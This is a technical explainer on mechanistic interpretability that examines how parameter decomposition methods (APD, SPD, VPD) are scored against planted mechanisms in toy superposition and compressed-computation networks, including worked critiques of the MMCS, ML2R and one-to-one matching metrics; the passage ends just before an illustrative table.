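# Scoring recovered mechanisms against a known ground truth in toy networks

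## Toy networks and the mechanisms they are thought to contain

Mechanistic interpretability is machine learning research that tries to work out a neural network's algorithm from its weights and internal activity. The weights are large tables of numbers, with nothing to mark where one part of the algorithm ends and the next begins. A single neuron often takes part in several unrelated computations, so researchers have built methods that propose parts other than single neurons. The set of parts that a method proposes for a network is called a *decomposition*, and each part is called a *component*.

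The components are supposed to match the network's *mechanisms*, the parts that each perform one piece of the computation and that the network needs on only some inputs. *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a network that stores the fact that the sky is blue. The fact may occupy many neurons in several layers. On inputs where the network uses the fact, changing the weights that store it changes the output. On all other inputs, a researcher could delete the fact's contribution to those weights without changing the output. Deleting or scaling down a part to see whether the output changes is called *ablation*.

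Nobody has a list of the true mechanisms in a large network. A researcher can still check whether a decomposition's components reproduce the network's output and whether each input needs only a few of them, but a poor decomposition can do well on such checks. Braun and colleagues point out that a neuron-by-neuron description is a perfectly accurate account of what a network does, yet divides it into the wrong parts. In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) decompose a language model with 67 million parameters, and they concede in a footnote that one would first have to accept philosophically that networks beyond toy size have such mechanisms at all.

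A *toy network* is a small network that researchers build or train so that they can know its internal workings in advance. They list what they take to be its true parts, the *planted mechanisms*, and use the full list as an *answer key* for scoring a decomposition. Despite the name, nobody put the mechanisms into most of the test networks by hand. Researchers trained each of these networks on a task so simple that they think they know what it must have learned, though they have disagreed about what at least one of them learned.

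### The toy model of superposition

The test network that recurs most often comes from *Toy Models of Superposition*, which Nelson Elhage and colleagues published in 2022. It computes

$$\hat{x} = \mathrm{ReLU}(W^\top W x + b)$$

Here $x$ is a list of numbers, one for each *feature* of the input. The matrix $W$ has fewer rows than columns, so multiplying by $W$ gives a shorter list, and multiplying that by the transpose $W^\top$ gives a list of the original length. The network then adds a bias $b$ and applies ReLU, which turns every negative number into zero. Training pushes the output to match the input.

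Braun and colleagues use two sizes of TMS network. TMS 5-2 has five features and two hidden dimensions, and TMS 40-10 has forty features and ten hidden dimensions. In both, each feature is active with probability 0.05. Active features take values between 0 and 1, and inactive features are zero.

Five features cannot all have perpendicular directions in a plane. The trained network instead gives them overlapping directions, an arrangement called *superposition*, which works tolerably as long as few features are active together. The overlap causes *interference*, the unwanted effect that one feature has on the output for another.

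With two hidden dimensions the columns of $W$ often settle into a regular polygon, which makes the network easy to draw. Take an ideal pentagon, with five columns of length one, 72 degrees apart:

$$W = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0.309 & -0.809 & -0.809 & 0.309 \\ 0 & 0.951 & 0.588 & -0.588 & -0.951 \end{pmatrix}$$

Column $c$ is the direction in which the network writes feature $c$ into the plane. The dot product of two columns is the cosine of the angle between them. It is 1 for a column with itself, 0.309 for neighbouring columns, and −0.809 for columns two steps apart. All the interference in this network comes from the dot products between different columns.

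Braun and colleagues propose one mechanism per feature. The matrix $Z^{(c)}$ has the same shape as $W$, keeps column $c$, and is zero everywhere else:

$$Z^{(c)} = W_{:,c}\, e_c^\top$$

where $W_{:,c}$ is column $c$ of $W$, and $e_c$ is the vector with a one in position $c$ and zeros elsewhere.

The case for these matrices starts with two facts that need no experiment. They sum to $W$, since each column of $W$ appears in exactly one of them. Each also seems as simple as a part could be, because it has rank one, the lowest rank a nonzero matrix can have, so it depends on only one direction of its input and produces output along only one direction.

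The remaining claim is that the network needs $Z^{(c)}$ only when feature $c$ is active. This is clear for the first multiplication, because $Wx$ is a sum of the columns of $W$ weighted by the feature values, and a column whose feature is zero adds nothing. The second multiplication, by $W^\top$, takes the dot product of the hidden vector with every column, whether or not that column's feature is active, but the claim still holds because of the bias and the ReLU.

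Suppose every entry of $b$ is −0.309 and feature 1 alone is active, at 1. With the full $W$, the hidden vector is column 1, and its dot products with the five columns are 1, 0.309, −0.809, −0.809 and 0.309. Adding the bias gives 0.691, 0, −1.118, −1.118 and 0. ReLU leaves 0.691 on feature 1 and zero elsewhere. Now put $Z^{(1)}$ in place of $W$. The hidden vector is the same, but the dot products are 1, 0, 0, 0 and 0, because the other columns are gone. The bias turns these into 0.691 and four values of −0.309, and ReLU again leaves 0.691 on feature 1 and zero elsewhere. So on this input the other four mechanisms make no difference to the output. (The output is 0.691 and not 1 because the bias that wipes out the interference also eats into the signal. Longer columns with a larger bias could return the full 1.)

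The match can fail when two features are active. If features 1 and 3 are both at 1, the full network wrongly outputs zero on both of them and 0.309 on feature 2, whose column lies between theirs and picks up interference from each. The sum $Z^{(1)} + Z^{(3)}$ outputs zero everywhere, so column 2 affected the full network's output even though feature 2 was off. If features switch on independently, only about 2 percent of inputs in TMS 5-2 have two or more active. In TMS 40-10 the figure is about 60 percent, so the claim there depends on the interference being small. Braun and colleagues call the matrices only "reasonable candidates" for the true mechanisms.

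Strictly, mechanism $c$ also includes entry $c$ of the bias. Braun and colleagues treat all the biases as one extra component that is active on every input, rather than decomposing them.

Standard matrix factorizations cannot produce this answer key. Singular value decomposition, the usual method for splitting a matrix into rank-one pieces, returns at most as many pieces as the matrix's rank, which is two for TMS 5-2. To find all five mechanisms, a method must allow more components than there are dimensions. The larger version of the network has an answer key of forty matrices, built the same way. Braun and colleagues added it because decomposing the small version proved brittle, and they suspect that strong interference in the two-dimensional space caused this.

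### The other test networks

*Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey, 2025) inserts an identity matrix $I$ into the middle of the superposition model, so that it computes $\mathrm{ReLU}(W^\top I W x + b)$. This leaves the output unchanged for a given $W$ and $b$, but adds $I$ to the ground truth as a single mechanism, of rank two in the small version and rank ten in the large one. The mechanism is unusual because the network needs it on almost every input.

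The insertion tests whether a method splits such a mechanism into ever finer pieces. A method that works on activations can always add more specialised parts to its account of a linear map, each active more rarely than the last, whereas a method whose components must sum to the weights cannot. If the components have rank one, the small identity matrix requires two and the large one requires ten, so the correct totals are seven (five columns plus two) and fifty (forty plus ten). Any set of two or ten such components is acceptable, provided that it sums to $I$.

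The *compressed computation* model of Braun and colleagues has 100 inputs and must compute $x_i + \mathrm{ReLU}(x_i)$ for each. Each input is active with probability 0.01, and active inputs lie between −1 and 1. A fixed random matrix maps the inputs to a vector of width 1000, the *residual stream*. A single layer of 50 neurons reads from this stream and adds its result back, and the transpose of the random matrix then maps the stream to the outputs. Random directions in 1000 dimensions are close to perpendicular, so applying the matrix and then its transpose already returns roughly $x_i$. The 50 neurons therefore have to supply the 100 ReLU terms.

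The trained network spreads each function over several neurons and uses each neuron for several functions. Its error is lower than that of a network that gives each neuron its own function and ignores the other fifty functions. However, when a single input is set to 1, the trained network still returns about 1.6 instead of the correct 2.

There is no formula like $Z^{(c)}$ for the true mechanisms here. In both papers, the matrix that leads into the neurons is expected to contain 100 mechanisms, one per function. Braun and colleagues also list one mechanism per function for the matrix that leads out of the neurons, but Bushnaq and colleagues conclude from their own decomposition that this whole matrix is a single mechanism of rank 50.

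Two further networks do the same task with the neurons spread over several layers. One has 25 neurons in each of two layers and computes 100 functions, and the other has 17 in each of three layers and computes 102. A planted mechanism in these networks has weights in every layer, so a method that treats layers separately will return it in pieces that someone has to combine.

Braun and colleagues also report one network whose mechanisms they built in by setting the weights by hand. Its inputs are four control bits and a number between 0 and 5. Each bit switches on one trigonometric function of the number, and the output is the sum of the functions that are on. A separate group of ten neurons approximates each function.

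### How the methods propose components

All of a network's weights, written in one long row, form a single vector. *Parameter decomposition* looks for components of the same length that add up to this vector. The three methods discussed here are Attribution-based Parameter Decomposition (APD), from Braun and colleagues, Stochastic Parameter Decomposition (SPD), and a successor to SPD called adVersarial Parameter Decomposition (VPD).

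APD starts with a fixed number of components, somewhat more than the number of ground-truth mechanisms. It uses 50 for the 40 features of TMS 40-10 and 130 for the 100 functions of the compressed computation model. Training then adjusts the components to meet three objectives: they must sum to the original weights, a small selection of them must reproduce the network's output on each input, and the selected components should have low rank.

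To select components, APD estimates how much each one matters on a given input. An exact calculation would require running the network for every combination of deletions, which is infeasible, so APD uses an *attribution* instead. It multiplies the gradient of the output with respect to the weights by the component, which gives a first-order estimate of the effect of deleting that component. APD keeps the components with the largest attributions, runs the network on their sum alone, and penalises any difference from the original output. The number of components it keeps is a setting, $k$, which in practice is an average over a batch of inputs, so one input may get more components than another. For example, with $k$ at 1.28 and a batch of 2048 inputs, APD activates components 2621 times in total across the batch.

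APD encourages low rank by penalizing singular values, which measure how strongly a matrix acts along each of its directions. This penalty also falls when a component shrinks in magnitude, even if its rank stays the same. The experimenter has to choose $k$ in advance, which means guessing how many mechanisms a typical input uses, and this guess matters when interpreting APD's scores.

SPD drops both devices and instead splits each weight matrix into rank-one *subcomponents*, each the product of a column vector and a row vector. A matrix can have more subcomponents than it has rows or columns, as superposition requires. Because each subcomponent already has rank one, SPD needs no penalty to keep them simple.

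SPD replaces attributions with a very small network for each subcomponent, trained alongside it to predict its *causal importance* $g$ on the current input, a number from 0 to 1. If $g$ is 0, it should be possible to remove the subcomponent, wholly or in part, without changing the output. If $g$ is 0.95, it should be possible to shrink the subcomponent by up to five percent. To test these predictions, SPD multiplies every subcomponent by a random number between its $g$ and 1, runs the network with the resulting weights, and penalises any change in the output. Setting every $g$ to 1 would pass this test trivially, so a further penalty pushes the predictions towards zero, and a subcomponent should end up with a high $g$ only on inputs where the network needs it.

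When a mechanism has rank greater than one or has weights in several layers, SPD splits it into several subcomponents, which must be grouped into a component after training. In the toy networks, Bushnaq and colleagues did not need an algorithm for this because they already knew which subcomponents belonged together. That is reasonable in a first test, but it means that the ground truth is used both to assemble these components and to score them.

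Two other families of methods, both based on activations, serve as comparisons. A *sparse autoencoder* learns a large dictionary of directions and reconstructs a layer's activations on each input as a sum of a few of them. Its components describe what the layer represents on that input but do not describe the weights. A *transcoder* is built similarly, but it predicts a layer's output from the layer's input, so it can replace the layer. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, trained transcoders on language models of up to 1.4 billion parameters to trace computations through the models' blocks of neurons, called MLP sublayers.

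### Three senses of faithfulness

The literature calls decompositions "faithful" for different reasons, and the scores are hard to read without keeping the reasons apart.

*Parameter faithfulness* means that the components sum to the network's weights. APD, SPD and VPD all train for it. It does not apply to a transcoder, which has weights of its own.

*Output faithfulness* means that the selected components reproduce the network's output. Braun and colleagues note that this is the weaker of the two requirements, because components that sum to the network's weights must together reproduce its behaviour, while different weights can produce the same behaviour. In the pentagon, for example, the product $W^\top W$ depends only on the lengths of the columns and the angles between them, so turning all five columns counterclockwise by 30 degrees leaves the network's output unchanged on every input.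 Five components made from the turned columns would be as output-faithful as the true ones, but they would sum to the wrong matrix.

A decomposition is *mechanistically faithful* if it computes the output the same way the network does. Olah (2025), in *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, an informal note from Anthropic, uses sorting as an analogy: many algorithms produce the same sorted list, so the list does not show which one ran. Olah thinks the field underrated this problem when it moved from sparse autoencoders to transcoders. If a sparse autoencoder finds directions that make activations understandable, those directions are a legitimate description of what the activations contain, even if they turn out to be clumsy for studying computation. A transcoder, however, models the computation itself. It can be sparse, readable and accurate on familiar data while computing its answers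 differently from the network, and its outputs may then differ from the network's on unfamiliar data.

Parameter faithfulness and output faithfulness together do not guarantee mechanistic faithfulness. Braun and colleagues show this with a construction that works on any network. Its components are a set of specialist networks, each good at one task and none related to how the original network works, plus one last component equal to the original weights minus the sum of the specialists. The components sum to the original weights, and on each task a single specialist reproduces the original network's output.

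The columns of the turned pentagon can serve as the specialists. Five components are these columns, and the sixth is $W$ minus their sum. When feature 1 is active at 1, the first component alone gives the correct output, 0.691 on feature 1 and zero elsewhere. Keeping the sixth component alongside the first raises the output on feature 2 from zero to 0.208. An unnecessary component would not have this effect, so the sixth cannot be called unnecessary just because the first gives the correct output without it.

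This is why the parameter decomposition papers ask for more than one successful deletion. Braun and colleagues require that ablating any combination of the inactive components, partly or wholly, leave the output unchanged. In the VPD paper, Bushnaq and colleagues make this a definition and call a decomposition mechanistically faithful if every subset of components that includes the causally important ones is sufficient to compute the output. This definition is narrower than Olah's idea, since it concerns what happens under ablation rather than how the network computes, but one can test it. The test can only be partial because the possible ablations are endless. APD relies on its gradient estimate, SPD draws ablations at random, and VPD searches for the ones that change the output most.

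## Geometric evidence: matching components to planted mechanisms by direction and length

The superposition model has the simplest ground truth of the test networks. Each planted mechanism is a matrix with one column of $W$ and zeros everywhere else, so the same column of a component that recovers it should match in direction and length. Braun and colleagues score APD with one number for direction and another for length, and Bushnaq and colleagues use the same two numbers for SPD.

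### Direction and length, column by column

The direction score is the *mean max cosine similarity*, or MMCS. Let $P_c$ be component $c$, let $P_{c,:,j}$ be its column $j$, and let $m$ be the number of features, which is also the number of columns of $W$:

$$\mathrm{MMCS} = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m}\max_c \frac{P_{c,:,j}\cdot W_{:,j}}{\lVert P_{c,:,j}\rVert\,\lVert W_{:,j}\rVert}$$

The fraction is the cosine of the angle between column $j$ of the component and column $j$ of $W$. It is 1 if the two point the same way, 0 if they are perpendicular and −1 if they are opposite. For each column of $W$, the formula takes the highest cosine across all components, then averages these values over the columns.

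The length score is the *mean L2 ratio*, or ML2R. It takes the component with the highest cosine for column $j$, here written $c^*(j)$, and divides the length of its column by the true length:

$$\mathrm{ML2R} = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m}\frac{\lVert P_{c^*(j),:,j}\rVert}{\lVert W_{:,j}\rVert}$$

In the ideal pentagon, column 2 is (0.309, 0.951) and has length one. If the best component has (0.4, 0.8) in that position, the cosine is 0.989 and the length ratio is 0.894.

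In SPD, $P_c$ is a rank-one subcomponent $U_c V_c^\top$. Its column $j$ is the vector $U_c$ scaled by $V_{c,j}$, so all columns of $P_c$ lie along one line.

MMCS comes from work on sparse autoencoders. Lee Sharkey, Dan Braun and Beren Millidge used it in Conjecture's *[Interim research report] Taking features out of superposition with sparse autoencoders* (2022) to compare the directions an autoencoder learned with the known directions they had used to generate its artificial training activations. An autoencoder can learn the right directions in any order, so the score uses the best match for each direction. Their autoencoder held every learned direction at length one, so they had no lengths to compare. But the components of a parameter decomposition must add up to $W$, so a wrong length there is an error.

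The published scores, with standard deviations, are:

| Network | Method | MMCS | ML2R |
|---|---|---|---|
| TMS 5-2 | APD | 0.998 ± 0.000 | 0.893 ± 0.004 |
| TMS 40-10 | APD | 0.996 ± 0.003 | 0.935 ± 0.001 |
| TMS 5-2 | SPD | 1.000 ± 0.000 | 0.993 ± 0.002 |
| TMS 40-10 | SPD | 1.000 ± 0.000 | 1.010 ± 0.007 |
| TMS 5-2 with identity | SPD | 1.000 ± 0.000 | 0.992 ± 0.010 |
| TMS 40-10 with identity | SPD | 1.000 ± 0.000 | 1.031 ± 0.001 |

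A cosine of 0.998 corresponds to an angle of about 3.6 degrees, and 0.996 to about 5 degrees. SPD's 1.000 is rounded, so its angle is below 2 degrees but not necessarily zero. The scores in the last two rows cover only $W$, because the ground truth doesn't specify how to split the inserted identity matrix.

### Why APD's components are too short

APD's components point in almost exactly the same direction as the planted mechanisms, but they are about 11 percent too short in TMS 5-2 and 6.5 percent in TMS 40-10. Braun and colleagues call this *shrinkage*, after a similar effect in sparse autoencoders, and suspect that a trade-off between two of APD's training objectives causes it.

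Shortening a component lowers the penalty on its singular values but may raise the output error of the selected components. If this error is lowest at the correct length, then near that length it grows with the square of the shortfall, while the penalty falls in proportion to the shortfall. A small amount of shrinkage therefore always lowers the total loss.

Braun and colleagues observe that the components still sum to $W$, so if the best component supplies 0.893 of a column, the other components must supply the missing length. They speculate that each component picks up small amounts of several planted mechanisms because of interference, which adds noise to the original network's output. In their account, a component can reproduce some of this noise by including a little of the columns that cause it. Shrinkage is worse in TMS 5-2, where interference is stronger, but this is weak support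 because it comes from only two networks, with different training settings for each.

They explain the shrinkage in the compressed computation model differently. Inputs to that model have one active feature on average, but APD selects an average of 1.28 components per input. In most batches, APD therefore has more components to activate than there are active features, and it uses the surplus by splitting some functions across several components.

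Bushnaq and colleagues attribute SPD's length ratios being close to 1 to its penalty on causal importances rather than singular values, since causal importances can shrink a little without changing any weights. This argument is fairly convincing, but the comparison with APD does not isolate the effect of the penalty, because SPD also dropped the fixed number of selected components and the gradient attributions.

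SPD's lengths are also slightly wrong in the larger identity model. The ratio there is 1.031 with a standard deviation of only 0.001, so the components are consistently about 3 percent too long, and other subcomponents must cancel the excess for the sum to equal $W$. Bushnaq and colleagues describe the shrinkage as negligible in all four models and do not discuss this slight excess.

### Wrong decompositions with perfect scores

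A score is only useful if bad decompositions get bad scores. Neither paper tests its scores on a deliberately wrong decomposition, but the formulas are simple enough to calculate the results by hand. The figures below are calculated from the definitions and are not published results.

If the only component is $W$ itself, the network has not been decomposed at all, yet MMCS and ML2R are both perfect. Column $j$ of this component is column $j$ of $W$, so every cosine and every length ratio is 1. The formulas compare column $j$ with column $j$ and do not depend on the rest of the component, so merging two or even forty mechanisms into one component does not lower either score.

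Comparing whole matrices fixes this. Treat the component $P$ and the planted mechanism $Z^{(c)}$ each as one long list of numbers and take the cosine between the lists, known as the Frobenius cosine:

$$\cos(P, Z^{(c)}) = \frac{\sum_{i,j} P_{ij} Z^{(c)}_{ij}}{\lVert P\rVert\,\lVert Z^{(c)}\rVert}$$

For $P = W$, this cosine equals the length of column $c$ divided by the length of the whole matrix. With five columns of equal length it is $1/\sqrt{5}$, or 0.447, and with forty it is 0.158. A component that merges two equally long columns has a cosine of 0.707 with either one. The cosine falls whenever a component contains anything outside its own column. In the VPD paper, Bushnaq and colleagues use a Frobenius cosine to compare parts of attention layers, but the published scores for the superposition model are all computed column by column.

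SPD is much less vulnerable to the whole-matrix case than APD is, because the columns of a rank-one subcomponent all lie on one line. The pentagon's five columns lie on five different lines, so one subcomponent cannot line up exactly with two of them. An MMCS of 1.000 on the pentagon therefore requires five different subcomponents, even though the formula includes no check for this.

Two gaps remain. The first is that MMCS and ML2R can miss a merge of two features whose columns point in opposite directions, because those columns lie on one line. For example, four features in two dimensions can form a square, with columns (1, 0), (0, 1), (−1, 0) and (0, −1). A subcomponent with $U = (1, 0)$ and $V = (1, 0, -1, 0)$ contains columns 1 and 3 in full. Another can contain columns 2 and 4, so two subcomponents account for four planted mechanisms with an MMCS and an ML2R of exactly 1. SPD's training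 doesn't favor splitting such a pair either. When one of the two features is active, the merged subcomponent has a causal importance of 1, the same as a separate one would have. When both are active, it adds a smaller penalty than two separate ones would.

A weaker version of this works when columns are only roughly opposite. In the pentagon, columns 1 and 3 are 144 degrees apart, and a subcomponent midway between column 1 and the reverse of column 3 has a cosine of 0.951 with both. Pairing columns 2 and 4 similarly and giving column 5 its own subcomponent yields an MMCS of 0.961 from three subcomponents. SPD's score is clearly higher, but the example shows that an MMCS of about 0.95 would establish little in two dimensions.

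The other gap is that a subcomponent may match one column perfectly and still have weights in other columns. These stray weights would have to cancel across subcomponents for the sum to equal $W$, but four vectors in a plane can cancel in many ways, so the scores alone do not rule this out. For TMS 5-2, however, both papers also show the components, and each of the five large ones visibly contains one column and little else.

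If two identical half-size copies replace each $Z^{(c)}$, the ten components still sum to $W$ and each copy points in exactly the right direction, so MMCS stays at 1 while ML2R drops to 0.5. With three equal copies, ML2R drops to a third. The drop is large, but other faults can cause it too. A ratio of 0.5 could come from two half-size copies of every component, or from single components at half their proper length with the remainder scattered elsewhere.

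APD's published ML2R on the small model is 0.893. ML2R would be almost the same, 0.9, if four of the five mechanisms were intact and the fifth were split into equal halves. Nothing suggests that APD split a mechanism this way, and the drawing of its components is evidence against it, but the average alone cannot distinguish one mechanism cut in half from five that are each a tenth too short. Errors can also cancel in the average. If half the components had a length ratio of 0.9 and half had 1.1, ML2R would be a perfect 1.

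Choosing the best component by direction alone causes a further problem. If a mechanism is split into two pieces, one with 95 percent of the length and the other with 5 percent, the ratio comes from whichever piece points slightly closer to the target. ML2R could then be 0.95 or 0.05 for practically the same decomposition.

A distance would avoid several of these ambiguities. The ratio $\lVert P - Z^{(c)}\rVert / \lVert Z^{(c)}\rVert$ is 0 for a perfect component, 0.5 for a half-size copy, 1 for a zero matrix and 2 for the whole pentagon matrix offered as one component. The whole matrix therefore scores worse than the zero matrix, which seems right.

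### How well random components score

MMCS takes the best match among all the components, so it rises as components are added, even when they are random. It rises quickly in a space with few dimensions, such as the two-dimensional space of TMS 5-2.

The expected score in a plane follows from elementary geometry. The angle between a random direction and the target is equally likely to be anything from 0 to $\pi$ radians. The smallest of $n$ such angles is $\pi/(n+1)$ on average. Bushnaq and colleagues gave SPD 20 subcomponents on TMS 5-2, and with 20 random directions the closest is on average $\pi/21$ away, or 8.6 degrees. The average cosine of the smallest angle is

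$$1 - \frac{\pi^2}{(n+1)(n+2)} + \frac{\pi^4}{(n+1)(n+2)(n+3)(n+4)} - \cdots$$

which is 0.979 for $n = 20$ and 0.79 for $n = 5$.

Twenty random subcomponents would get an MMCS of 0.979, so with this many subcomponents only scores between about 0.98 and 1 are informative. SPD's score of 1.000 is better than the random baseline.

Requiring the components to sum to $W$ does not help much. If we subtract the sum of 18 random rank-one subcomponents from $W$, the remainder has two rows, so its rank is at most two and it can be written as the sum of two more subcomponents. All 20 then sum to $W$ exactly. The 18 random ones alone have an expected MMCS of about 0.975, and adding the other two cannot lower it.

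In more than two dimensions, the calculation needs the full distribution of cosines between random vectors. *Research update sparse autoencoder features are bimodal*, a study of directions learned from a small language model, derives that in $K$ dimensions this cosine is distributed like $x/\sqrt{x^2 + y}$, where $x$ is a standard normal variable and $y$ is a chi-squared variable with $K-1$ degrees of freedom. The probability that the highest cosine among $M$ random directions is below a given value is the probability for one direction raised to the power $M$.

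The same study compared learned dictionaries of different sizes in a 128-dimensional space. The best-match cosines fell into two groups, one near 1 and one near 0.3. Random dictionaries, used as a baseline, produced almost exactly the same group near 0.3. Without this baseline, readers might have mistaken a cosine of 0.3 for partial recovery.

On TMS 40-10, which has ten hidden dimensions, APD had 50 components. SPD had 200 subcomponents, according to its training log, Goodfire's *SPD paper report*, where the name of a run with 40 features and 10 hidden dimensions includes "C200". The formula above gives an expected MMCS of about 0.66 for 50 random components and 0.76 for 200. The published scores of 0.996 and 1.000 are far higher. The scores on the larger model are therefore much stronger evidence of recovery than those on the smaller one, although they look nearly the same in the table.

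Comparing whole matrices also lowers the chance level, because more numbers would have to agree by luck. For TMS 5-2, the target is then a list of ten numbers instead of a direction in a plane. Twenty random 2-by-5 matrices of unrestricted rank would have a best Frobenius cosine of about 0.57 on average, compared with 0.979 column by column. For 50 random matrices on TMS 40-10, the average best Frobenius cosine is about 0.11.

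ML2R can reveal some poor matches that MMCS cannot. In SPD's run on TMS 5-2, 15 of the 20 subcomponents ended with negligible weights, but MMCS still includes their directions in the search for the best match because a cosine does not depend on length. If one of these subcomponents had been the closest match for just one of the five columns, its length ratio would have been close to zero and ML2R would have dropped to about 0.8. The measured ML2R of 0.993, with a standard deviation of 0.002, makes that very unlikely. Together, the two scores give good evidence that every column of $W$ has a subcomponent with the right direction and length in that position, which neither score establishes alone.

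### Matching in both directions, and one to one

MMCS averages over the planted mechanisms, so it measures whether each one has a matching component. Adding components can raise it but not lower it. Measuring whether each component matches a planted mechanism requires averaging over the components instead, and the two averages can differ greatly. *Stitching SAEs of different sizes* points out this asymmetry for two dictionaries trained on GPT-2, with 768 and 1536 features. Finding each feature's nearest neighbour in the other dictionary gives 768 values in one direction and 1536 in the other.

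The reverse average would detect components that resemble nothing in the ground truth in a space with enough dimensions, but not in a plane. Every direction in the plane lies within 36 degrees of one of the pentagon's five columns, so random directions have an average best cosine of about 0.94.

Neither direction prevents one component from matching several mechanisms. A comment under *Do sparse autoencoders find true features* accurately describes MMCS as an average over "non-unique nearest neighbors". *One-to-one matching* prevents this by pairing each component with at most one planted mechanism, and each planted mechanism with at most one component.

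Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *SynthSAEBench*, a benchmark that tests sparse autoencoders on artificial activations, score the match in this way. Their *mean correlation coefficient*, or MCC, which they take from earlier work, is

$$\mathrm{MCC} = \frac{1}{\min(L, N)}\sum_{(i,j)\,\in\,\text{matching}} \lvert w_j \cdot d_i\rvert$$

where the $w_j$ are the $L$ learned directions, the $d_i$ are the $N$ true directions, and all have length one. Despite the name, the quantity inside the sum is the absolute value of a cosine. The matching is the one with the largest total, which the *Hungarian algorithm* finds without trying every possible pairing.

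A small example shows the difference from MMCS. Suppose three components have these cosines with three planted mechanisms:

| | Component A | Component B | Component C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mechanism 1 | 0.96 | 0.80 | 0.10 |
| Mechanism 2 | 0.94 | 0.20 | 0.30 |
| Mechanism 3 | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.20 |

Component A is the best match for all three mechanisms, so MMCS is the average of 0.96, 0.94 and 0.90, which is 0.933. This can happen when cosines are computed column by column, because A may contain approximate versions of all three columns.

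Under one-to-one matching, only one mechanism can be matched to A. If that is mechanism 1, which has the highest cosine with A, the cosines for the other two sum to at most 0.40, and the average over all three is 0.453. The Hungarian algorithm finds a better assignment, matching mechanism 3 to A (cosine 0.90), mechanism 1 to B (0.80) and mechanism 2 to C (0.30), for an MCC of 0.667. The large drop from 0.933 shows that the higher score relied on matching A to several mechanisms.

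A weakness of the formula is that it divides by the number of pairs, $\min(L, N)$, rather than the number of planted mechanisms. If $W$ is the only component, there is one pair. Its value is 1 with column-by-column cosines, so the MCC is also 1. Dividing by the number of planted mechanisms would give 0.2 for the pentagon, which is more sensible.

In Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's recommended set-up, the autoencoder has 4096 learned directions and the data contain 16,384 true features, so at least 12,288 features must go without a partner. The choice of denominator keeps these from counting as failures. The autoencoder is deliberately small because a real language model presumably has more features than any autoencoder trained on it. When a toy network's decomposition has enough components to match every planted mechanism, there is no similar reason to leave unmatched mechanisms out of the score.

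One-to-one matching does not detect duplicates when components outnumber mechanisms. If there are two half-size copies of each $Z^{(c)}$, one copy is matched, the other is left over, and the MCC is still 1. Because the MCC uses absolute values, a component equal to $-Z^{(c)}$ would also count as a perfect match, although its weights have the wrong sign. MMCS gives that component a cosine of −1. Leftover and duplicated components can be found by counting, and Chanin and Garriga-Alonso add a separate count of how many different true features the learned directions match.

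### Comparing contributions when no column is the target

The compressed computation model requires a different comparison. The fixed random matrix, $W_E$, mixes the inputs before they reach $W_\text{in}$, the matrix that leads into the neurons, so no column of $W_\text{in}$ belongs to a single function. Braun and colleagues instead calculate how much each neuron contributes to each function. For function $i$ the contributions are

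$$(W_{U[i,:]}\, W_\text{out}) \odot (W_\text{in}\, W_{E[:,i]})$$

Each bracket is a list of 50 numbers, one per neuron. The first shows how strongly each neuron affects output $i$ through $W_\text{out}$, the matrix that leads out of the neurons, and $W_U$, the matrix that leads to the outputs. The second shows how strongly input $i$ feeds into each neuron. The symbol $\odot$ multiplies the two lists entry by entry. A large positive result means that the neuron contributes strongly to computing function $i$.

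Braun and colleagues then put each component's matrices in place of $W_\text{in}$ and $W_\text{out}$ and plot the contributions of the predominant component for each function under those of the original network. Their formula takes a maximum over components but doesn't specify whether it selects one component for all neurons or can select a different one for each neuron. Under the second reading, several components that each match only some of the neurons could together look like a single good one. The word "predominant" in their caption suggests the first reading.

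In the APD plots, the same neurons stand out for the component as for the network, though the component's values are somewhat smaller because of shrinkage. Braun and colleagues would not want a perfect match, because the network's contributions include interference from other functions, which a component for one function should leave out. The plots are therefore hard to use as a score, since nobody has specified how much a correct component should deviate from the network's values.

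The whole network offered as one component exposes the problem. Its contributions equal the network's for all 100 functions, interference included, so it matches more closely than the true mechanisms would. (This too follows from the formula and is not a published test.)

Bushnaq and colleagues use a stricter version for SPD. They replace only $W_\text{in}$ with a single rank-one subcomponent and keep the sum of all subcomponents for $W_\text{out}$. The 50 neurons then read every function with the same pattern of weights, up to a scale factor, so one subcomponent cannot match 100 functions with different patterns. Chance matches are also less of a concern than in the superposition model, because the best of 100 random directions in 50 dimensions has a cosine of only about 0.35 with a target.

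Bushnaq and colleagues plot the network's value against the subcomponent's for all 5000 contributions (50 neurons for each of 100 functions). The points lie close to the diagonal. The match is also close for the three-layer network, but for the two-layer network the subcomponents' contributions tend to be slightly too large. They do not know why, but suggest that poorly chosen training settings may be responsible.

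This is fairly good evidence about $W_\text{in}$, but it does not test how SPD divides $W_\text{out}$, the matrix on which APD and SPD disagree, because the calculation uses $W_\text{out}$ as a whole. SPD's contributions are closer to the network's than APD's are, and Bushnaq and colleagues count this in SPD's favour. But APD's plots looked good enough for Braun and colleagues to report one mechanism per function in both matrices, which suggests that a plot can look good even when the division is wrong.

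The network that Braun and colleagues wrote by hand would allow the most exact comparison, because they know which function each weight belongs to. They show the result in a diagram that colours each weight by its function. Most of the weights in each APD component have the same colour. Some components also contain weights that are zero in the original network, and some output weights that should belong to two of the components appear in others. Braun and colleagues say they picked this example from many runs and that small changes in training settings led to very different results. The diagram shows that APD can come close to the right components in this network, but not how often it does.

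## Evidence from counting: dead, merged, duplicated and missing components

The diagram of the hand-written network shows which functions' weights ended up in which component. Researchers can turn this kind of inspection into a score by counting how many components carry each planted mechanism and how many planted mechanisms each component carries. The second count identifies components that carry several mechanisms at once, which is the error that MMCS and ML2R handle worst.

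### The error table

Take a table with one row per component and one column per planted mechanism, and put a mark wherever a component carries a mechanism. If the decomposition is correct and has no spare components, every row and every column contains exactly one mark. There are four ways to depart from this:

- An empty row is a *dead component*.
- A row with two or more marks is a *merged component*.
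- A column with two or more marks means *duplicated components*, several of which share or repeat one mechanism.
- An empty column is a *missed mechanism*.

The hard part is deciding what earns a mark. For the superposition model, one simple option is to measure what share of each column of $W$ a component $P$ contains:

$$s_{P,j} = \frac{P_{:,j}\cdot W_{:,j}}{\lVert W_{:,j}\rVert^2}$$

The share is 1 if $P$ contains column $j$ in full and 0.5 if it contains a half-size copy. (This measure is an illustration and does not come from the APD or SPD papers.) Here are invented shares for seven components of the pentagon network, with planted mechanisms M1 to M5:

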